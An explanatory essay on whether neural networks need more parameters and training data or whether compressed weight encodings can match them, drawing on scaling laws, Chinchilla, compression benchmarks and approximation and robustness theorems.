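# Are more parameters and more data necessary, or can compressed encodings match them?

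## What is the disagreement, and what exactly is counted?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (Schmidhuber, 2014) describes the standard form as many simple connected units, or neurons, each of which produces a number. Input neurons take their numbers from outside, for instance the pixels of an image. Every other neuron typically multiplies each number it receives by the weight, or strength, of the connection that carried it, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Engineers usually arrange the neurons in layers. In a dense layer, every input connects to every output through its own weight, so the number of weights grows quickly. For example, 1,000 neurons that all connect to one another need a million weights.

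A parameter is a number that training sets, and in an ordinary network every weight is one. The training program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the correct answer, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces this error. It repeats this over many examples. The goal is generalisation, meaning a small error on inputs that were not in the training data. A language model trains on text, cut into words or pieces of words called tokens, and learns to predict the next token from those before it. Its loss is its average error on unseen text, measured in nats per token or bits per byte. In either unit, a lower loss is better because it means the model gave a higher probability to the text that came next.

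More parameters let a network represent more complicated functions, which is not always an advantage. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) illustrates this with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. A straight line continues it with 10, but a polynomial with five free coefficients can pass through the same four points and continue with 42 or any other number. A network with too many parameters for its data can fail in the same way, which is known as overfitting. The textbook remedy is fewer parameters or more data, yet deep learning has mostly improved by adding parameters and data together.

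### Two positions

The best-known defence of scale is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. It argues from the history of AI that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had worked on methods built around human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with learning from self-play added to search. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, statistical models beat systems that contained hand-written knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed edge detectors with learned networks. Sutton argues that because the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, methods that can use more of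 it eventually overtake those that cannot.

This argument concerns the number of parameters only indirectly. In an ordinary network, each weight requires roughly one multiplication whenever the network uses it, so adding weights is the most obvious way to use more computation. It is also unclear how well today's largest models fit the lesson. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this with Sutton in *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton called it "an interesting question". He said that large language models use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them.

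The case for compressed encodings rests on regularity. In *A Frequency-Domain Encoding for Neuroevolution*, Koutník, Schmidhuber and Gomez (2012) reason that if a task is regular, the weights of a network that solves it will be regular too. In video, for example, neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so the weights attached to them will probably be similar. Such weights are redundant, so a much shorter description can reproduce them. The ideal description would be the shortest program that generates the network. The length of that program is the network's Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can compute in general, although a search can approximate it from above. Zador argues similarly from biology that the human genome is far too small to list the brain's connections, so it must contain rules for producing them.

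This draws on Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Large networks appear to violate it, but *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the apparent conflict rests on a naive encoding that spends the same number of bits on every weight. A network with a billion weights may still be simple if a short description is enough to generate them. The second position can therefore accept that large networks work well while claiming that they need fewer independently trained parameters than they have weights.

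Stated this way, the two positions conflict less directly than they appear to. A network whose million weights are generated from a thousand trained numbers can still use as much computation as any other network of its size. The most general version of the compression approach in Schmidhuber's survey also searches through programs in a universal language, favouring short and fast ones, and search is one of the two techniques Sutton recommends.

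The conflict arises when a researcher chooses the regularity by hand. An encoding that assumes neighbouring weights are similar contains a human idea about space, and Sutton warns against building in ideas about space, objects or symmetries. Yet in his own account of vision, he grants that modern networks kept convolution, which applies one small set of weights at every position in an image and so removes most of the parameters a dense layer would have. At least one hand-chosen regularity has therefore stayed in use through decades of cheaper computation. It seems more productive to ask how many others deserve to be kept, and whether a general procedure could find them without human help.

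### Four quantities

Calling one network "smaller" than another can mean at least four things: it has fewer trained parameters, takes fewer bits to store, needs less computation per use, or was trained on less data. In an ordinary dense network the first three rise and fall together, which is probably why people treat them as one, but a compressed encoding can reduce one without reducing the others by the same proportion.

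A compressed encoding has a code, which is a short list of M trained parameters, and a generator, which is the rule or small network that turns the code into the P weights of the network that runs. Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations*, warns against reporting only M, which leaves out the generator, or only P, which implies that every weight can vary independently. M can become meaningless if the generator is unrestricted, because a single real number has infinitely many digits, and the generator could use them to produce every possible setting of the P weights.

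**Stored bits.** That trick fails on a real computer because each number has finite precision. A code of M numbers with b bits each can take only 2^(Mb) values, so it can select at most that many networks. The generator may need storage as well. Zhang notes that a general linear generator for P weights contains P × M + P fixed entries, none of which counts as a trained parameter. With a million weights and a code of 1,000 numbers, that comes to about a billion fixed entries, a thousand times the number of weights. The code saves storage only if a formula or a short random seed can rebuild those entries.

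**Computation per use.** The usual estimate of training compute for an ordinary model is 6ND floating-point operations (FLOPs), where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Roughly two of the six operations run the model forward and four compute the corrections to its weights. The estimate assumes that the model uses each parameter once per token, which is not true of a looped model because it runs the same block of layers several times. *Parcae* (2026), a study of looped models, counts a layer of N parameters that runs ten times as 10N when estimating computation. *The Framework Tax* (2023) makes the same point about weight tying in general, which can reduce the parameter count without reducing the required computation.

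A model can also have many parameters but use relatively little computation. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) compares three versions of the Transformer, the design behind most language models: the standard version, one that reuses its layers, and one that has a very large number of parameters but activates only some of them for each token. Their ranking reverses when the measure changes from parameters to computation or speed. *Trading Parameters for Accuracy in MambaVision for Chest Radiograph Classification* (2026) slims one stage of image models for chest X-rays, which removes 19.7% to 35.7% of all parameters but only 5.2% to 10.7% of the computation. In the smallest model, that stage originally held 58.1% of the parameters and accounted for 19.8% of the computation.

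There are two ways to count training data, because a model may train on the same text more than once. In one setting of *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), models make ten passes over a collection of 10 million words and so process about 130 million tokens. The token total determines the computation, but the size of the collection is the relevant figure for how much text a model needs.

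*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, shows how far the four can diverge in practice. AI agents rewrote the training program of a small language model, minimising a different resource in each search. Every result had to stay below a loss of 1.05 bits per byte, slightly above the original program's loss. The best search for fewer parameters cut them from 50.33 million to 13.20 million. A different program cut the training tokens from 399 million to 152 million, and another cut the computation per token from 239 million FLOPs to 52 million.

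The agents looking for fewer parameters found a design that stores one block of layers and applies it eight times, instead of storing eight separate blocks. This reduces the number of parameters but does not by itself reduce computation. In a follow-up, Chen and colleagues ran new searches starting from a program with 14.09 million parameters. One search reduced the program's computation by a third without adding parameters, while another, for faster training, increased its parameters by a quarter. Reducing one quantity therefore sometimes increases another.

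### One layer, three ways

For example, a dense layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has 1,000,000 weights, all of which are parameters, and applying it once takes about 1,000,000 multiplications.

Now suppose that the weight matrix W is the product of a 1,000 by 10 matrix U and a 10 by 1,000 matrix V, so its rank is at most 10. Training sets only the entries of U and V, 10,000 in each, for a total of 20,000 parameters. The layer multiplies its input by V and then by U, without computing W, and each step takes 10,000 multiplications. Both the parameter count and the number of multiplications are one-fiftieth of what a full 1,000 by 1,000 matrix requires.

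Training could instead set 1,000 frequency coefficients. Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Training and Generating Neural Networks in Compressed Weight Space*, place such coefficients in one corner of an otherwise empty matrix and apply an inverse cosine transform, the operation that turns a compressed JPEG image back into pixels. This produces a full matrix of 1,000,000 weights. The layer has a thousandth as many parameters, but it still requires 1,000,000 multiplications once decoded. Decoding adds more computation and must be repeated throughout training because the coefficients keep changing.

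| Layer | Trained parameters | File size at 16 bits per number | Multiplications per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,000,000 | 2 MB | 1,000,000 |
| Factored at rank 10 | 20,000 | 40 kB | 20,000 |
| Generated from 1,000 coefficients | 1,000 | 2 kB (2 MB in memory once decoded) | 1,000,000 once decoded |

The last entry depends on how the layer runs. Because the 1,000 coefficients fit into a corner of about 45 by 45, a programmer could skip the decoding and apply the transform to the input instead. This would take roughly 91,000 multiplications, far fewer than a million but still about 91 times the number of parameters.

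Neither short form can represent every matrix. The factored layer is limited to matrices of rank 10 or less, and the generated layer to those that its 1,000 chosen frequencies can build. Experiments are needed to determine whether a useful network lies within those limits.

### Three comparisons

"Same performance with fewer parameters" doesn't specify which network the compressed one was compared with. Irie and Schmidhuber's experiment is useful because it includes more than one comparison. They used a standard dataset of about 90 million characters to train recurrent networks that read text one character at a time. They measured performance in bits per character, where lower is better.

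| Network | Trained parameters | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 47.0 million | 1.29 |
| Compressed with frequency coefficients | 4.8 million | 1.44 |
| Ordinary small network | 4.8 million | 1.47 |

The compressed network performs 0.15 bits worse than the uncompressed one and has 90% fewer parameters. This kind of comparison shows how much of the large network's performance remains after encoding. It cannot show that the encoding is the reason, because the original network may have been larger than the task required, in which case an ordinary small network would have performed equally well.

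The result also depends on how much loss still counts as "the same". When Chen and colleagues varied this limit in shorter searches, one search method needed 26.5 million parameters to stay below 1.02 bits per byte, 18.9 million for 1.05, and only 0.7 million for 2.0.

**A matched-parameter comparison** sets the compressed network against an ordinary one with the same number of trained parameters. Here the advantage shrinks to 0.03 bits, and Irie and Schmidhuber conclude that the large compressed network does not improve much on the small one. This is the right test of whether an encoding makes better use of each parameter. It reveals little about the computation needed to run each network, since the compressed one may do better because it performs several times more computation. A block that runs eight times should outperform the same block run once, and parameter counts alone don't show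 how much of the gain came from the extra runs.

**A matched-compute comparison** gives both networks the same amount of computation. A network that decodes its weights from frequency coefficients is compared with the uncompressed network, because both multiply by matrices of the same size. The uncompressed network does better, 1.29 to 1.44. Factoring the layer at rank 10 reduces both parameters and multiplications, so an ordinary small network is a fair comparison on both. A looped model is compared with an ordinary model that has as many separate blocks as the loop has passes.

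This test shows whether an encoding is useful when computation is scarce. An encoding that fails it can still make sense for a device with little storage. Equal computation also doesn't guarantee equal data, since under the 6ND estimate a model half the size can train on twice as many tokens with the same computation. The outcome may also change with the budget. Chen and colleagues took one program found in ten-minute runs and retrained it for an hour. It was ahead of the original for about 51 minutes, but by 60 minutes the original had the lower (better) result, 0.930 bits per byte against 0.948, in part because the agents had tuned the program's learning schedule to short runs.

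## What do scaling laws show about parameters and data?

Comparing two networks at one size doesn't show how they would compare at another, so researchers use scaling laws. They train many models with the same design and training recipe but different numbers of parameters (N) and training tokens (D). They then fit a formula to the models' losses on unseen text and use it to predict the loss of models too expensive to train more than once.

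The most widely used formula is

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. Researchers usually interpret it as the unpredictability of the text, since even a perfect model cannot predict with certainty which word a writer will choose next. The term A·N^(−α) is the extra loss from using a finite number of parameters, and B·D^(−β) is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these terms shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from the fit.

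Because the parameter and data terms are added together, increasing either parameters or data changes only the corresponding term. This is the main quantitative reason to think a good model needs a lot of both.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss fell as a power of parameters, data and compute over several orders of magnitude. They concluded that most additional compute should go into larger models. For ten times the compute, their rule calls for a model about 5.4 times larger but less than twice as much data. Developers followed this advice. GPT-3 and Gopher, two flagship models of the period, were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

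Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed a compute budget and trained models of several sizes with it. Training compute is roughly 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, so a larger model must train on fewer tokens. A model that is too small lacks capacity and one that is too large trains on too little text, so the best size lies in between. They repeated this for several budgets and found that parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate as compute increases.

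For Gopher's compute budget, this meant a model a quarter of the size trained on four times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained such a model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters. So one of the best-known results in favour of scale also showed that a model could do better with a quarter of the parameters, at about the same training compute and without any special encoding. Anyone who claims that a compressed network matches a large one should therefore show that the large one was not undertrained.

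*Agentic Large Language Models* attributes the disagreement with the 2020 result to extrapolation from the early part of training, which favoured large models trained for too few steps. Another cause was that Kaplan and colleagues' parameter count excluded the embedding table, which stores a list of numbers for each token. That table is a large share of a small model, so a scaling law can depend on what counts as a parameter.

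The Chinchilla fit needed correction as well. Its published constants gave an optimum of 40 billion parameters for Gopher's compute budget, or roughly 60 tokens per parameter, while another of the paper's methods, on a different dataset, gave 73 billion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the formula and showed that the published constants were inconsistent with the paper's other two methods. The refitted constants agreed with the advice to scale parameters and tokens equally. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters barely changes with compute because it is proportional to compute raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β), and the exponents α and β are nearly equal.

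The formula is less accurate at the extremes. Sardana and colleagues trained small models on far more text per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio, and reported in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) that the models kept improving, but more slowly than the fitted laws predicted. No single set of constants fit both their 150-million-parameter model and the larger ones. This matters because training a small model for a very long time is the simplest alternative to a large one.

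### A worked example

Muennighoff and colleagues refit the scaling law for C4, a public collection of web text, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They assumed that α and β are equal and obtained about 0.353 for both, with E ≈ 1.87, A ≈ 521 and B ≈ 1,488. The best ratio of tokens to parameters is then (B/A)^(1/α), or about 20, which is the usual rule of thumb.

Doubling N multiplies the parameter term by 2^(−0.353), or 0.78, so it removes about 22% of that term. Doubling D does the same to the data term. Starting from Chinchilla's size, the formula gives:

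| Model | Parameter term | Data term | Loss (nats per token) | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.078 | 0.077 | 2.025 | 1× |
| Parameters doubled | 0.061 | 0.077 | 2.008 | 2× |
| Tokens doubled | 0.078 | 0.061 | 2.008 | 2× |
| Both doubled | 0.061 | 0.061 | 1.991 | 4× |

Doubling either the parameters or the training tokens lowers the loss by 0.017 nats. Doubling both lowers it by 0.034, which raises the probability the model assigns to the correct next token by about 3.4% on average but takes four times the compute. Halving the parameter term or the data term of the loss would take about seven times as many parameters or tokens, respectively.

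Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, was much less balanced. Its parameter term is 0.048 and its data term is 0.133. Doubling its data would have lowered its loss by 0.029 nats, nearly three times as much as doubling its parameters.

With the same constants, more data can make up for fewer parameters only up to a point. A model with 35 billion parameters could match Chinchilla's loss with about 3.5 trillion tokens and 26% more compute. One with 17.5 billion would need about 24 trillion tokens and more than four times the compute. Below roughly 10 billion parameters, the parameter term alone exceeds Chinchilla's total loss above E, so no amount of data would be enough.

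This makes the claim that parameters are necessary precise: for any loss close enough to E, there is a minimum number of parameters. But the minimum depends on A and α, which describe the models in the fit, and on extrapolation beyond those models. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), which refits five published sets of results, lists the available Chinchilla data as 245 training runs with at most 16.2 billion parameters and 318 billion tokens. Chinchilla itself exceeds both maximums by a factor of more than four.

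### Eighty models on new text

Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, tested whether the pattern holds for recent models from many developers. To get text the models were unlikely to have trained on, they collected 7,000 pieces published around July 2026, including fiction, news, scientific papers and code. A model that predicts text well can also compress it well, because likely words get short codes. They therefore scored 80 models by compression rate, the size of the compressed text as a percentage of the original. Like loss, this rate measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better.

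With P as the number of parameters in billions, the best fit was

compression rate = 3.200·P^(−0.290) + 5.328

The curve accounts for 91.5% of the variation between models. Any formula of this shape flattens as P grows, so the flattening doesn't mean that scaling has stopped working. Each doubling of P removes about 18% of the rate's excess above 5.328. Going from 1 to 2 billion parameters lowers the rate by 0.58 percentage points, and going from 10 to 20 billion lowers it by 0.30. If the curve continued beyond the largest models tested, which had about 36 billion parameters, a model ten times larger would lower the rate by about another 0.55 points, roughly as much as going from 1 to 2 billion.

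The 91.5% is easy to overinterpret because the formula has no term for training data or compute. A larger model uses more compute on the same text, so part of the effect the fit attributes to parameters is probably due to compute. The fit also has a typical error of 0.29 points, so two models of the same size can differ by as much as the gain from doubling parameters from 10 to 20 billion.

Tan and colleagues also fitted a curve to only the 20 models that no model of equal or smaller size had beaten. This fit accounts for 99.2% of the variation, partly because selecting the best model at each size removes most of the scatter. The drop in the constant from 5.328 to 5.016 is more informative. If the constant measured only the unpredictability of the text, it should not depend on which models are in the fit, so at least some of the apparent floor is due to the models.

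One comparison in the results supports the case for parameters more directly. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, has 34.7 billion parameters but activates only about 3 billion of them for each token. Its average compression rate is 6.24 (lower is better). Qwen3.5-4B, an ordinary model from the same family, uses all of its 4.2 billion parameters for each token and averages 6.98. The larger model does better with roughly the same computation per token or less, which suggests that stored parameters are useful in themselves and not only because they add computation. The developer may have trained the two models differently, though, so the difference may not come from parameter count alone.

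The compression rate leaves out the size of the compressor. A model with 31 billion parameters at 16 bits each takes up about 62 GB, far more than the text samples. If the model counted as part of the description, as it would for Kolmogorov complexity, none of the 80 models would compress the test set.

### Does a law make parameters necessary?

A scaling law describes how loss changes as developers enlarge one kind of model, so it cannot show that a different kind would need as many parameters. Kaplan and colleagues found that the depth and width of a standard Transformer had little effect on loss when they fixed the parameter count. Parameter count alone did not determine loss across designs, though, because Transformers that reuse the same layer did slightly better than standard ones with the same number of parameters. They did slightly worse with the same amount of computation. Researchers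 have since fitted separate laws for looped models, sparse networks, low-precision weights and repeated data.

A different design can improve on a scaling law in two ways. It can reduce A, which saves the same proportion of parameters at every size, or increase α, which saves a larger proportion as models grow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives an example of the second, though it measured loss against compute instead of parameters. It fitted separate curves to Transformers and to LSTMs, the recurrent networks that preceded them, and found that the Transformers' loss fell faster as compute increased. The Transformers' advantage therefore grew with scale, which a law fitted only to LSTMs would not have predicted.

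In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured how much capability developers get from each parameter. They trained a series of reference models and estimated how large a reference model would have to be to match a given model's benchmark scores. A model's density is that size divided by its actual parameter count, so a 4-billion-parameter model that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. The highest density among open models doubled about every three and a half months.

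That would be a reduction of more than tenfold a year in the parameters needed for a given score. It is strong evidence that no particular parameter count is required, but it is not evidence for compressed encodings, because the newer models are mostly ordinary networks trained for much longer on better data. Some of them also learned from the outputs of larger models. Benchmark questions may also have leaked into the newer models' training text.

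The results of Tan and colleagues allow a rough check on text that is much harder to leak into training data. Mistral-7B, released in September 2023 with 7.2 billion parameters, has an average compression rate of 7.02. Qwen3.5-4B, from early 2026, has a rate of 6.98 with 4.2 billion parameters. That is 1.7 times fewer parameters after about 29 months, whereas a doubling of density every three and a half months would have allowed a reduction of roughly 300-fold. The comparison involves only two models, and Xiao and colleagues didn't measure compression. Still, the difference is so large that most of the gain in density is probably in the skills that benchmarks test, and much less of it in predicting text in general.

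Qwen3.5-4B compresses all ten kinds of scientific and code text better than Llama-2-13B, a 2023 model three times its size, but does worse on fiction, news and both sets of encyclopedia articles. Newer training recipes seem to have changed both what models use their parameters for and how efficiently they use them.

**Less compute for the same capability.** Other estimates concern compute, which need not fall at the same rate as parameters. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) places models and benchmarks on a common scale, where a model's expected score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmark. According to Epoch AI, a research group, the framework can then distinguish gains due to more training compute from those due to better software. Ho and colleagues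 estimate that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about sixfold a year.

A direct, small-scale experiment found slower progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined model designs and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained each combination with up to 10^19 FLOPs, and scored the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for the same score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or less than twofold a year.

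Several factors may explain the gap between sixfold and twofold. Patel and Han used only public methods and left out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for good answers. They also caution that small models may benefit more than large ones from carefully selected data. They think the main achievement of model research was to make larger training runs possible, for instance by keeping them stable. If they are right, much of the progress in algorithms made scale more useful instead of replacing it.

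Size itself may be another cause. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help little or even hurt in small training runs and become valuable only in large ones. Researchers have mostly tested compressed encodings on small networks, so their results, whether good or bad, may not hold for large ones.

Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling paper and now chief science officer at Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, used less than 10^26 FLOPs of training compute. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which is compatible with his claim about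 algorithms if finding better ones takes many training runs. Although 10^26 FLOPs is modest by current standards, it is about 170 times what Chinchilla used. Kaplan's figures don't include parameter counts, so they don't show whether Anthropic's models became smaller.

His data also show that loss does not fully measure ability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical loss after the initial training on text, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference came from reinforcement learning, so a scaling law for loss could not have predicted it. Even if a model needs a certain number of parameters to reach a given loss, it may not need that many to reach a given ability.

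### Why power laws, and what could change them

Whether a better encoding could change A or α depends partly on why loss follows a power law. The two main explanations lead to different expectations.

*A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) starts from the idea that real data vary in far fewer ways than their raw format allows. Photographs of a face have millions of pixels, but most of the variation comes from a smaller number of factors such as angle, lighting and expression. The number of independent factors is the dimension of the data, d. A network approximates the correct function by dividing this d-dimensional space into regions and using a simple function in each.

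Suppose the number of regions is proportional to N. Each region is then about N^(−1/d) wide, because halving the width in every direction takes 2^d times as many regions. If the network fits a straight line or plane in each region, its error there is proportional to the width squared. The loss depends on the square of that error, so it falls as N^(−4/d), which gives α ≈ 4/d. An exponent of 0.353 would correspond to about 11 dimensions. Sharma and Kaplan confirmed the relationship in small networks trained on artificial data, where they could control d.

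On this account, an encoding that needs half as many parameters per region reduces A and leaves α unchanged. To increase α, it would have to reduce the number of dimensions the network must learn. Built-in symmetry can do this, because a network that treats a rotated object as the same object doesn't need separate regions for each angle. An encoding might also produce many regions from a few trained numbers if the correct function is regular enough.

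*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) suggests that a model learns many separate skills or facts, starting with those that are useful most often. Suppose the k-th most common one is needed with a frequency proportional to k^(−(α+1)). A model that has learned the first n still makes errors on the others, whose frequencies add up to a remaining loss proportional to n^(−α). If each skill takes a fixed number of parameters, then n is proportional to the parameter count N, and the loss falls as N^(−α). The total loss can decline smoothly even though the model acquires each skill suddenly, as Michaud and colleagues observed in a network that learned many small artificial tasks.

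The theory also predicts the data exponent β. If a model must see a skill a certain number of times to learn it, rare skills require much more text, and β should equal α/(1 + α), or about 0.26 for an α of 0.35. The corrected Chinchilla fits put β close to α, so the simplest version of the theory doesn't match them well.

If it is roughly right, an encoding saves parameters by storing each skill in fewer of them. Halving the parameters per skill would halve the number needed to reach any given loss, so the 10-billion minimum in the example above would become 5 billion. The saving could grow with size if rare skills reuse parts of common ones, as long division reuses subtraction. It would be much smaller if most rare items were unrelated facts, such as people's dates of birth, because a list without regularities has no short description.

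## What does mathematics say a short code can describe?

A list of unrelated facts, such as dates of birth, has no short description because there are more possible lists than short codes. A code of b bits can select at most 2^b networks, whatever the generator, as long as the designer fixes the generator before seeing the facts. Otherwise the designer could put the facts in the generator and leave the code empty.

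Suppose a model must answer a million questions, and each answer is drawn independently from 1,024 equally likely options. There are 1,024^1,000,000 possible answer lists, or 2^10,000,000. A code that can represent all of them needs 10 million bits (1.25 MB), which is 625,000 numbers at 16 bits each. A code of 9 million bits could represent at most one list in every 2^1,000,000. If some errors are allowed, one model can represent every list close enough to its own answers, but getting 90% of the answers right still takes about 8.5 million bits.

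Despite this bound, a short code can describe a long list of facts that follow a rule. If the answer to question i were the remainder of i² after division by 1,024, a one-line program could produce the whole list. The bound limits how many lists a code can cover, but it doesn't make any particular list hard to describe. Most tasks probably include both facts that follow a rule and facts that don't, and an encoding can save space only on those that do.

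### One number can hold any dataset

There is no similar bound on the number of parameters, because a single number can have any number of digits. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, fits arbitrary datasets with one parameter. The method writes each value as eight binary digits and joins them all into one long number between 0 and 1. The first eight digits give the first value. Multiplying by 2^8 and dropping the whole-number part moves the next eight digits to the front, and so on. Boué then turns this procedure into a smooth formula:

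f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α)

Here α is the parameter, x is the position of a value in the list, and τ is the number of binary digits per value. Depending on α, the formula draws animals or reproduces a recording of a man saying "Hello world".

None of this compresses the data, because encoding a thousand values at 8 bits each requires an α with about 8,000 binary digits, or 2,400 decimal ones. The formula doesn't generalise either. Boué used it to encode 95 daily values of the S&P 500 stock index, and it produced random numbers after the last one.

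An unrestricted generator can use the same trick, and Zhang shows that some natural restrictions don't prevent it. Requiring the weights to change continuously with the code isn't enough, because a continuous curve can pass through every point of a P-dimensional space. For a finite list of tasks, even a smooth polynomial curve can pass through the right weights for each one. Limiting how fast the weights can change rules out space-filling curves.

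### What a linear generator can do

Zhang's main theorem covers affine generators, in which each weight is a fixed weighted sum of the M code numbers plus a constant. Frequency coefficients and ordinary weight sharing work this way, but a generator network usually doesn't. The network that uses these weights must be a fully connected ReLU network, whose neurons pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

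The task is to approximate functions of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, with outputs between −1 and 1. The functions must change gradually: for two inputs a distance r apart, the outputs differ by at most r^α, where α is at most 1. (This α has nothing to do with Boué's parameter or the exponent in scaling laws.) The designer chooses one network and one generator for all these functions, and only the code may differ between them. Zhang then takes the error at the worst input for the worst function. With the best possible design, and apart from factors that depend only on α and d, this error is

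(P · min{M, P})^(−α/d)

To show that a network can achieve this, Zhang divides the input space into small cells and stores the function's values as small steps up or down, written in the digits of the code numbers. A network with depth proportional to P can read a number of digits proportional to P from each code number, so it recovers about P·M values. This is enough for cells about (PM)^(−1/d) wide, and the function varies within a cell by roughly that width to the power α.

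To show that no design does better, Zhang considers functions with a small bump in each of K cells, pointing either up or down. There are 2^K such functions. To approximate them all with an error smaller than the height of the bumps, a network must be able to produce every pattern of ups and downs. If its weights depend on only M numbers, it can do this only when K is at most proportional to P·min{M, P}. With more cells than that, the error for some pattern must be about as large as a bump.

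With d = 2 and α = 1, and ignoring constant factors, a network with a million weights has an error of 10^(−4) if 100 code numbers generate the weights, and 10^(−6) if training can set each weight separately. Zhang also notes that if each code number has only b bits, a counting argument gives a separate minimum error of about (Mb)^(−α/d), regardless of P. The last column gives this minimum for b = 16.

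| Network | Trained numbers | Weights | Error with unlimited digits | Minimum error at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, small | 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.025 |
| Generated | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.025 |
| Ordinary, medium | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| Ordinary, large | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00025 |

If its code numbers can have unlimited digits, the generated network has a hundredth of the error of the small network with the same number of parameters. But its error is a hundred times that of an ordinary network using the same compute, and an ordinary network with 10,000 parameters matches its error with a hundredth of the weights. At 16 bits per code number, its guaranteed advantage over the small network disappears. To reach an error of 0.0001, each of the 100 code numbers would need about a million bits. Most of the theoretical gain therefore comes from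 storing more information in each number, as in Boué's formula.

The table shows only how the error scales. For d = 2, Zhang's proof that the error is achievable covers only networks with at least 2.7 billion weights. The constants, which Zhang did not try to optimise, are also so large that, unless P·M exceeds about 7 × 10^18, the guaranteed error is no lower than that of a network that always outputs zero.

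The theorem also doesn't show whether training would find the right code. A tiny change in the function can require an abrupt change in the code, which is a difficulty for training methods that adjust parameters in small steps. Zhang designed the generator by hand, so the result doesn't apply to the random generators that many experiments use. The theorem concerns the worst function in a very broad class, and a useful function may have much more structure.

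### Fitting noisy data smoothly

Noise in a dataset's labels is irregular by definition, so it is a natural test of how small an encoding can be. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, cite earlier proofs that a ReLU network can memorise N labelled points with about √N parameters, apart from logarithmic factors. For a million points, that would be roughly 1,000 parameters. A million arbitrary yes-or-no labels contain a million bits, so each parameter would need about 1,000 bits.

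Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, also require the network to be smooth. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. A network with a large L may change its answer after a tiny change to an image. They prove that if a network with p parameters fits n noisy points in d dimensions, L is at least about √(nd/p), up to logarithmic factors. Keeping L near 1 therefore takes about n·d parameters, while a network with only n parameters has an L of at least about √d.

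The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- The parameters have a limited size, and a small change in them has a limited effect on the output.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function is nearly constant over most of them. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere have this property.
- The labels contain noise, and the network fits them more closely than a perfect predictor of the underlying pattern would. It must therefore have memorised some of the noise.

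The proof is another counting argument. A single function with Lipschitz constant L is nearly constant on random inputs, so the probability that it matches n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). Among F such functions, the probability that at least one matches is at most F times as large, so a fit is very unlikely unless ln F is at least nd/L². A network with p parameters of limited size can produce only about e^p meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors, so p must be at least about nd/L².

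For compressed encodings, the relevant p is the number of trained parameters, because Bubeck and Sellke count a shared weight only once. Generating more weights from the same code doesn't help unless the output is extremely sensitive to the code. Zhang's construction is that sensitive because it reads many digits from each number. If it reads D digits from each of M numbers, the logarithmic factor grows in proportion to D and the bound applies to roughly M·D, the total number of digits. Bubeck and Sellke also show that the law can't be avoided by distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. Distillation can gain at most a factor logarithmic in the size of the large network.

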